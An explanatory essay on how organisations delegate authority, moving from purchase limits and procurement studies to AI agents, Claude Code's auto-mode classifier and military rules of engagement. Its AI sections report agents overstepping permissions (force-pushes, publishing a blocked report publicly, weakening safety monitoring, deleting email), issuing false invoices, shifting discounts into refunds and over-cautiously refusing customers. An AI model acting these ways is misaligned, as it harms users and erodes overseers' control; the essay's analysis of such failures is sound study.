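| Dismissal of an employee | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a discipline manager, who runs one technical area, needs $32,000 of pump parts that are in the budget. The manager can approve the order alone. A $62,000 order would need a general manager's approval. The policy bans splitting orders to get around a limit, so the discipline manager could not place two $31,000 orders instead.

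Suppose a generator fails and a replacement also costs $32,000, but nobody budgeted for it. The manager's limit for unbudgeted purchases is zero, so the request goes up at least two ranks, to a general manager who can approve up to $100,000. The company decides whether to spend money on something when it sets the budget, and it hasn't yet made that decision for the generator.

An office lease at $20,000 a month for five years costs $1.2 million in total, but AVZ measures leases by their present value, which gives later payments less weight. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the lease comes to about $986,000 and the chief executive can sign it. At 6%, it comes to about $1,035,000 and the board has to decide. The policy sets no rate, so whoever chooses it may also determine whether the lease needs board approval.

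The amounts vary widely between companies. A member of NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, describes a company where every vice president can approve up to $1 million and the board sees only what exceeds $25 million. The schedules all refer anything over the limit to a higher level. AVZ also lets an executive raise someone's limit while a colleague is away, but only in writing, for a stated period and never above the executive's own limit. When that period ends, the purchasing software automatically restores the old limit. Some brokers forgot to do this after raising their trading limits.

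### When a small sum is material

As a catch-all, AVZ also refers to the board anything that may have a "material impact" on the company, and Mitie refers any decision likely to have such an impact from any perspective, including its reputation. If a supervisor at the mine spends $90 on a gift for a safety inspector, the purchase is within the supervisor's limit but can still meet that test because it could lead to a bribery case, and the board will hear of it in advance only if the supervisor recognizes that risk.

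Accountants have had to decide what "material" means because they correct only the errors in a company's accounts that matter to investors. Many used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of earnings was probably too small to matter. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, on companies that exploited this by deliberately recording errors below a percentage ceiling and then calling them immaterial.

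The SEC's staff responded in August 1999 with Staff Accounting Bulletin 99. The bulletin (Federal Register, 1999) allows the 5% rule as a first step but not as a substitute for a full analysis. The test is whether a reasonable person would be quite likely to care about the error. The bulletin's examples include small errors that turn a loss into a profit, raise managers' bonuses or conceal an unlawful transaction.

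Suppose a company with 10 million shares reports a profit of $10 million, or $1.00 a share, which is exactly what analysts expected. If the true profit was $9.9 million, the error is only 1%, but it hides that the company earned $0.99 a share and missed the forecast. To see why the $100,000 matters, an accountant has to know what investors were watching for.

So the bulletin required people to use judgment where they had relied on a threshold. This was meant to catch small errors that matter, but judgment can also excuse large ones. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the SEC about errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in several periods. The managers usually acknowledged this and argued that other considerations mattered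 more. The SEC had asked about these cases, so they probably include more doubtful judgments than usual. Still, a company that tells an AI agent to "refer anything material" should expect it to overlook some small matters that are material and excuse some large ones.

### Contracts just under the limit

Governments also set thresholds for purchases, and because they publish their contracts, economists can see how officials respond. If a contract above $100,000 requires an open competition and one below it doesn't, an official who wants to choose the supplier has a reason to value it at $99,000. Suppose we would normally expect about 40 contracts between $95,000 and $100,000, and 38 between $100,000 and $105,000. If the counts are instead 60 and 18, a pattern economists call bunching, officials have probably moved about 20 contracts below the threshold.

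People also like round numbers, which could produce a similar pattern without any threshold. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, avoided this problem by comparing contract values before and after a Czech reform, so that any existing pattern canceled out. The reform introduced new thresholds below which public bodies could choose in advance which firms to invite. Palguta and Pertold found bunching just below the new thresholds for construction and services, and less of it for goods. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, whose owners the public can't identify.

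It is hard to see why honest officials who only wanted to save time would favor firms with hidden owners, though a hidden owner doesn't prove corruption. Other officials may trim a project to stay below the limit for better reasons, such as getting a school roof fixed before winter. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, studied Italian public works and found substantial bunching at bodies led by appointed officials, but not at those led by elected ones. The difference may depend on whom the officials had to answer to.

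An AI agent can favor purchases just under its approval limit without any corrupt motive. If it has to buy a printer and needs approval to spend more than $500, it can complete the task by buying a $499 printer, even if the owner would have preferred the $620 one. The owner can check the order history for this pattern by comparing the number of orders between $450 and $500 before and after setting the limit.

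### The London Whale

An agent can also stay within a limit by changing how the limited quantity is measured. In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made huge bets on the creditworthiness of companies. Rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale. The bets lost at least $6.2 billion. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

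One limit capped the office's value at risk, an estimate of how much its portfolio could lose on a bad day, at $95 million. In January the office exceeded that limit, which helped push the whole bank over its own limit for four days. At the end of the month, a separate review group at the bank approved a new model that the office had been developing to calculate the figure. The old model gave $132 million and the new one $66 million. This ended the breach, although the portfolio was as risky as before, and gave the traders room to add to their positions. Over the first quarter, the portfolio's net size roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

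The office replaced the old model because it believed that model overstated the risk. But JPMorgan's inquiry found that the new one ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved a measure of volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May. Early in the year, a different model had estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in twelve months, but a risk manager in the office had dismissed that figure as garbage.

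JPMorgan had limits, daily reports of breaches and an independent review of new models, which is more than most companies have for their AI agents. But it lacked a rule that trading must stop after a breach until someone outside the office has investigated. The review group also had to judge the new model while the office was over its limit and eager for an answer. A small firm could make a similar mistake if it based its purchasing agent's budget on likely losses and let the agent estimate the refund on each order. An optimistic estimate would then give the agent more to spend.

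### When the approver causes the delay

People can get around approvals, but the person who gives them is an agent too, and may be slow or have other interests. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers buy ordinary goods such as paper and pens for public offices. A government monitor has to approve the paperwork before a supplier gets paid.

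The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, which included cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. Another could earn bonuses for buying well, a third got both, and the fourth continued as before. The researchers recorded each item's features so that they could compare prices for goods of the same quality.

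Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the monitor didn't cause delays, plausibly because officers can do little to earn a bonus while their orders await approval. Officers with autonomy also spent more time on procurement, but this led to lower prices only where the monitor had been delaying approvals.

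This is some of the best evidence that a grant of authority can beat consultation, because the researchers assigned authority at random and measured actual prices. How far it applies to an AI agent depends on why the approver is slow. An owner who answers the purchasing agent's questions a week late costs the firm money much as a slow monitor does, but if the owner answers within minutes, autonomy can improve little. The officers, unlike an AI agent, also still had civil service careers to protect. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, recommends greater autonomy together with rigorous audits of purchases afterwards.

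### What an AI agent lacks

A company's written limits are only part of how it controls its employees' decisions. Audits, the courts and the fear of dismissal help enforce them, and an employee who is unsure how the company usually does things can ask a colleague.

Audit carries over best to AI agents because software can record every order an agent places and every page it reads. That is far more than an auditor learns about a human buyer, but someone still has to review the record.

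Dismissal carries over to AI agents only in part. An owner can switch off a bad agent, but the threat of this probably won't make the agent careful, and a replacement built on the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes. Liability stays entirely with people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that the two workers Luna hired are legally employees of Andon Labs. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary.

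Luna also shows how poorly an agent can grasp a company's customs. One of its workers arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the policy and needed a reminder. A human manager who had written such a policy would probably have remembered it by the third or fourth late arrival. After the reminder, Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal. People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*), so dismissal remained a reserved matter in practice.

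A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a human colleague when decisions need approval. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, that ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius had been giving too many discounts, so Anthropic added another agent as chief executive and required its approval for all financial decisions. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Like the Czech officials, the agents shifted their leniency to areas the rule didn't reach, although nothing suggests that they did so on purpose.

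Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Neither saw a problem when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and a human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until another human employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic also kept control of payments, so a person checked every purchase.

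A different kind of rule worked much better. Anthropic told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, and it counts this among the most effective changes. The shop's results improved, but Anthropic had also switched to newer models and added better tools, so nobody can say how much the procedure contributed. This rule was probably easier to follow because Claudius could look up a delivery time, whereas the chief executive had to judge how generous the business could afford to be.

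Agents with hardly any rules have done worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. When email providers blocked one agent, it sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. Those invoices made up most of the $12,431 the agents billed. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

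The agents spent about $360 on outside transactions and about $2,800 on running the AI models themselves. A limit on purchases would have left almost 90% of the spending uncapped. High model costs aren't unusual for a small business run by an AI agent. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days running the café's AI manager costs as much as the café takes in, or more.

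In December 2026, Andon Labs published a trial with more rules, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three leading models each ran five online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the models had to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy, and could not contact strangers to sell them things. All 12 sales came through advertisements, which suggests that the ban on contacting strangers held. However, the two trials differed in too many ways to credit the rules alone.

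All 15 businesses lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. It filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that allowed none, and it applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

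## How an AI model applies a written instruction

Some agents read their instructions too strictly, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the 24-hour rule, and others read them too loosely. Even with a written rule, a model has to decide whether the rule covers a given action.

Ordinary software can make that decision for a $500 limit, but not for most of the security rules that developers write. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined such rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a developer's standing instructions for Claude Code. An AI classifier estimated that the program's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and only 6.9% of those about authorization or approval. The overall estimate was too high, because human annotators confirmed only about 35% of the classifier's matches in a sample. A permission rule can block a particular command, file or web domain, but it can't enforce "never commit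 secrets", which depends on what a file contains. Most of these instructions therefore work only if a model reads them correctly.

### A model that reads the user's consent

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. It treats the user's request as standing consent to what the task needs, and a second model, the classifier, checks whether the agent's actions stay within that consent.

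Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any fixed rules that allow or forbid an action. Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the Python rule many users have written, so it narrows a policy that users chose. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

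The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules, then with the exceptions to those rules, and then with what the user authorized. The block rules cover actions such as destroying data, switching off logs and changing shared systems. One exception lets the agent install software packages the project already lists.

The last step is the hardest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and its later announcement give examples from the company's own use of the agent:

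| What the user asked for | What the agent tried to do | Why the request didn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code) | Delete branches on the shared server | The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
| "Cancel my job" | Cancel the job with the most similar name | That job could have belonged to someone else |
| Read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full control of the account | The role allowed far more than reading bills |

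In all three, the agent was trying to do what it had been asked, which makes this kind of overreach hard to spot.

The classifier sees the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md file and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the agent's actions, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

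### Mistaking a request for permission

The classifier works in two stages. A quick check gives a yes or no and blocks when in doubt. A slower check then reasons about the actions that the quick one flagged. Anthropic tested both on real and artificial actions:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed (of 52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
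| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms but raises the share of missed overreach from 6.6% to 17%. It runs only on actions the quick check flagged, so the additional misses are all actions that the classifier first flagged and then allowed after reasoning about them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. One user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent tried a force-push, which the user had not mentioned and which can overwrite the project's history on the server. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the next one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no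 fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be the kind that a classifier also misses.

The 0.4% false-positive rate produces many wrong blocks because it applies to a very large number of harmless actions. Suppose one action in a thousand is overreach. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten bad ones and wrongly block about forty good ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Each mistake does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task. But a user who keeps seeing wrong blocks may start to override them without looking.

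Anthropic reported in August that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while its human testers refused only 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through. However, the commands were plainly dangerous, so the experiment was more a test of spotting danger than of judging what a user had consented to. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

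Some misreadings happen because the model lacks relevant facts. An instruction to push code, for example, is routine if the repository is private to the team but causes a leak if it is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

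### How specific consent has to be

Under the current rules in Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not lift the block because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user says.

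Auto mode applies prohibitions more readily. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding for itself that the review has happened.

Reading permissions narrowly and prohibitions strictly makes sense when a wrong action does much more harm than a delay. Under this policy, "sort out the toner" would not authorize the small firm's agent to sign a one-year toner subscription. But the owner then has to know in advance which details will matter. If the owner must name the supplier, the term and the price before the agent can subscribe, the owner is in effect approving a single purchase rather than giving standing consent.

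A prohibition stated in conversation can also disappear. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, but in a long session the program shortens the older parts to save space. If it drops the message that said "don't push", the restriction no longer applies. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule. In 2026, an AI agent deleted email belonging to a safety researcher at Meta who had told it to "confirm before acting". A fixed rule against deletion, enforced outside the agent, wouldn't have depended on how the agent read or remembered the instruction.

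The system also has to know whose messages can authorize an action. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which covers agents that companies build on its platform, explains that only messages sent as the user's can show what the user wants, not text from a web page or another tool. But if a company passes its customers' messages to the agent as user messages, the customers can authorize actions too. When one agent gives a task to another, the first agent's instructions look like a user's to anyone who sees only the second agent's work. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still see what the human asked for.

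Most users rely on Anthropic's defaults for much of this policy, and those defaults change. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the default rules at launch, which blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch because they bypass review. The current version allows them in the repository where the user is working. A user who had never written a rule therefore gave the agent more freedom by installing an update.

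Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, distrusts protections of this kind because a model may judge the same case inconsistently. He prefers to run agents in a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to limit access to files and network connections. A sandbox is the better protection against a hijacked agent, but once it lets the agent reach the shared repository, its rules can't determine whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push. Users can combine the two protections by running auto mode inside a sandbox.

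### Testing the permission and not the action

A classifier could do well in such tests by learning that some actions are usually bad. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that makes this impossible. It has 50 scenarios, each with a single action in four versions, two that authorize the action and two that don't. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force but not after the manager has withdrawn it. A model that always blocks refunds or always allows them gets half of the refund cases wrong.

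Three security experts labeled the 200 versions separately and all agreed on 186. Jing and colleagues then tested eight systems on 160 of them, half authorized and half forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, and Safeguard, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies, made no mistakes. Three others each allowed between six and seventeen forbidden actions and refused between eight and fifteen authorized ones. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because actions such as refunds don't contain harmful content.

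A second test used 1,215 requests from existing access-control systems, whose correct answers follow mechanically from the rules. Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right. Its one wrong approval let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard got 84.2% right, mostly because it refused 174 of the 767 requests it should have allowed. In one of those refusals, a user had asked to view an expense claim she had submitted. The rules let submitters edit claims and let editors view them, but Safeguard did not combine the two rules. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests.

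These results fit Pochampally's finding that good models follow a clear written policy almost perfectly. They also show that a low rate of dangerous actions is weak evidence that a model is applying its instructions correctly. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out its reasons in a structured form, none of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because the model's answers were too badly formatted to read. Only ten of the 80 authorized actions went through. Forcing the model to use a valid format raised that to 71, and still no forbidden action went through.

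Adding a second reviewer isn't an easy way to improve safety either. When Safeguard reviewed everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it caught the one wrong approval but also refused 171 legitimate requests.

### Models that disagree about the same principle

Experts mostly agreed on the right answers to the scenarios, but broader instructions leave much more room for disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 was given control of an imaginary elevator and told to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The model was told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the elevator to keep them safe.

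He et al. took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether real chatbot answers complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was more than 85%.

Courts limit such disagreement with rules of interpretation, so the researchers tried twelve of them on the five principles that the models had disagreed about most. One rule was to keep to the narrow meaning of the text, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. Models given no rule disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five principles. Many of the rules reduced disagreement about "minimize assumptions about the user", but only a few did so for the principle about humanity's benefit.

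Rewriting the principles had a larger effect. He and colleagues had a single model follow each of the twelve rules in turn, counted each rule as a separate interpreter, and measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters who give each answer. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average was 0.413, about what it would be if one of the twelve interpreters dissented in every case. After another model reworded the principle to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033, equivalent to one interpreter dissenting in one case out of twelve.

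Some of that agreement came from making the rules less demanding. The original principle on torture and slavery required an answer to "discourage and oppose" them, while the new one only forbids an answer to "promote or condone" them. An answer that never mentions slavery clearly satisfies the new principle, but people could disagree about whether it satisfies the original. Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning, but a policy's owner might see one. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes readings more consistent but doesn't ensure that they match what the rule's author intended.

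Without guidance, all five models tended to read principles broadly. If a purchasing agent does the same, the effect depends on whether the rule permits or forbids something. The agent could take "you may order office supplies" to include a $450 coffee machine, but the same broad reading of "no signing of contracts" would stop it from buying anything. The experiment tested principles for chatbot answers on models that are now old, so a current agent may read its instructions differently.

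Several principles can also apply at once and conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied two collections of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each of 21 principles favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, either the principles that favored an answer agreed, or none favored either answer.

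Where the principles did agree on an answer, people still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and 6.9%. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since GPT-4o judged which answer the principles supported and could have been wrong. GPT-4o went against its own judgments less than 1% of the time.

Buyl and colleagues also used the conflicts to estimate how much weight people and models gave to each principle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human annotators ranked 37% of the pairs of principles in opposite order in one collection, and 22% in the other. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 53% and 16%. Two random rankings would differ on about half of the pairs, so in the first collection DeepSeek's priorities matched the annotators' about as well as a random ranking would. If an owner gives an agent several principles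 without ranking them, the ranking depends on the model.

### Fixed rules and judgment in the developers' own documents

AI companies face the same choices when they write instructions for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a chain of command, which determines which instruction applies when they conflict. Some rules are fixed, and others are defaults that developers or users can change. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories where the model must refuse or give a safer answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes for August 2026 that mostly concern other subjects, such as teenagers and false premises.

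*Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic mostly guides Claude by cultivating good judgment rather than by setting clear rules. It compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom an employer wouldn't give a rigid checklist. Anthropic's announcement of the document, *Claude's new constitution*, acknowledges that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and the company keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behavior. For other behavior, it explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them to unanticipated situations.

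The two documents therefore help an agent with different problems. If the firm's owner bans new suppliers and an employee asks the agent to use one, a ranking determines whose instruction the agent should follow, provided the company that set up the agent has said who outranks whom. But a ranking doesn't help the agent decide whether a $900 machine sold as two $450 parts is one order. An agent that understands why the owner set the limit is more likely to decide that correctly, but the owner will find its actions harder to predict.

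The October 2025 Model Spec asks the model to stay within the bounds of its task and express uncertainty, so that its mistakes do less damage. This is sensible, but an agent that misreads the bounds will believe it is staying within them. Anthropic doesn't leave scope to Claude's judgment alone. Auto mode launched with more than twenty default block rules, and the current list is much longer and detailed enough to cover deleting temporary files by age instead of by name.

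Failures happen even when rules are detailed and intentions are good. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The same month, Anthropic published a review of unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

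Auto mode tries to prevent such workarounds by telling the agent, after each block, to look for a safer path and not to get around the restriction. The agent then has to judge whether an alternative is a safer path or a workaround. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. That would have completed the task, and nobody had told Claude not to do it. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

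## Rules of engagement as standing authority to use force

A soldier guarding a checkpoint may have only seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching car, and a mistake either way can kill people. That leaves no time to consult a superior, so armies settle what they can beforehand in rules of engagement, which set out when and how their troops may use force.

The Secretary of Defense approves the US Standing Rules of Engagement, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) reprints the public parts of the June 2005 rules, but much of the rest is secret. Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States therefore wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a public model that any country can adapt.

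### Layers of authority

The standing rules apply to every US operation abroad. Commanders adapt them to a mission with supplemental measures, and soldiers carry a short summary on a card.

| Layer | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Secretary of Defense | Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted |
| Reserved measures | President, Secretary of Defense or a top regional commander | Permission to use a weapon that is otherwise off limits |
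| Local restrictions | Commanders below them | No shelling unless someone can see the target |
| Soldier's card | The unit's commanders, with their lawyers | Shout a warning before firing, if there is time |

Commanders at any level may tighten the rules but not loosen them. They must notify the Secretary of Defense when they tighten rules that the Secretary approved. This notice matters because each added restriction can leave troops less able to do their job, and several layers of command may each add one.

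Under the US rules of engagement, no supplemental measure can remove a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit. But commanders can limit when their soldiers fire in self-defense, because the rules treat individual self-defense as part of unit self-defense.

When the rules don't fit, a commander can ask for new ones. In an example by Cole and colleagues, a naval force enforcing a United Nations resolution asks for two: permission to use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and permission to enter a country's waters to disrupt smuggling. Headquarters grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General is about to try diplomacy, which the commander at sea may not have known. The reply also repeats every rule still in force, so that the latest message is always complete. (Even this model reply has a slip. One line names an older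 rule, 20C, as the newly authorized one, when it should be 20D.)

The commander in this example asks for a rule that will cover many later encounters instead of a decision about one ship. Similarly, an AI agent that has asked three times about replacing broken equipment could propose a standing permission to spend up to $700 on replacements.

### Opposite defaults

The US standing rules permit any measure that nobody has restricted. In Cole and colleagues' approach, by contrast, commanders must assume that they have no authority beyond self-defense to use a measure the rules don't mention.

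The American military uses both defaults. The document that contains the standing rules of engagement also has a separate set of rules for most work inside the United States, such as guarding bases and helping civil authorities. Under those rules, troops need the Secretary of Defense's permission to use a weapon or tactic that isn't on the approved list. The difference makes sense if a missing permission does more harm in a war abroad, where troops may need an unlisted weapon at once, than at home, where they work among their own citizens.

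Most AI agents work in conditions more like those at home. The small firm's owner usually answers within hours, and delaying a purchase that long rarely does much harm, so the agent should treat an unlisted action as forbidden until it has asked.

The permissive default is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only lawful weapons and tactics. The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians, among other things, and the *Operational Law Handbook* advises drafters not to restate those prohibitions. An owner who lets an agent do anything that isn't forbidden can't rely on a comparable body of law to limit how it handles routine tasks such as buying toner.

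### Judging hostile intent

Under either default, a soldier's right to fire in self-defense depends on whether there is a hostile act or hostile intent. The US rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, including force used directly to impede their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate, and people at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

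Two more terms, necessity and proportionality, are supposed to limit the response. Necessity exists whenever there is a hostile act or hostile intent, so it depends on the same judgment. Proportionality in self-defense allows enough force to respond decisively, which may be more than the attacker used, but the nature, duration and scope of that force should not exceed what is required. All four terms are standards, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and leave most of the judgment to the person on the spot.

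Cole and colleagues list possible signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon or coming within firing range, but warn that no checklist can settle the question. They also suggest ways to learn more before firing. A ship can radio a question or change course to see whether the other vessel follows. At a checkpoint, soldiers can set out signs, barriers and tire strips. Most innocent drivers will slow down, so a driver who doesn't is more likely to be a threat, although some who fail to slow down will be confused or frightened.

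An AI agent can often run similar tests. If a user asks it to "clean up old branches", it can check before deleting anything whether colleagues changed any of them this week. The check shows what a deletion would damage, but not whether the user meant the branches on the shared server.

### Commander's intent

Military orders also explain the purpose of an operation, called the commander's intent, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross the river. If the bridge collapses, soldiers who know about the convoy can look for another crossing instead of continuing to guard the bridge.

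Under the US standing rules, commanders are to consider their superior's intent along with the rules, the mission and the situation. Supplemental measures should also explain enough of the underlying policy to help with "unforeseen situations when immediate decisions and reactions are required". For the purchasing agent, a line about keeping the office supplied at a sensible price would serve the same purpose.

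Knowing the purpose doesn't give the company more authority. If the only other crossing is in a neighboring country that the rules forbid it to enter, the company has to ask. AI agents have failed to make this distinction. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public site, which served the purpose of its task but which nobody had authorized.

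### The Stark and the Vincennes

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. Its captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the rules of engagement treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly unless they showed hostile intent, and that the crew members he had spoken to lacked the information they needed to fire when the jet was ten miles away (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*).

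The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed the Stark rather than the rules, which it found let the ship defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". But an article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that having authority is different from expecting to use it. Iraqi jets had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and this one followed the usual pattern. American commanders in the Gulf were mainly worried about mines and political incidents.

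The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and both left the service. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the admiral who decided their case apparently chose against a court-martial partly because the attack was unexpected and the officers had worked to save the ship. Brindel, who had to retire at a lower rank, complained that the investigation "didn't go high enough" (Los Angeles Times, *Probe Didn't Go 'High Enough'*).

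American commanders then received revised rules. The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* later explained that these rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

On July 3, 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that military aircraft also used. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. Its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, and the captain shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The investigation concluded that stress and expecting an attack may have distorted how they read the data. It also held Iran partly responsible because the flight had passed over a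 battle, and the Navy punished no one.

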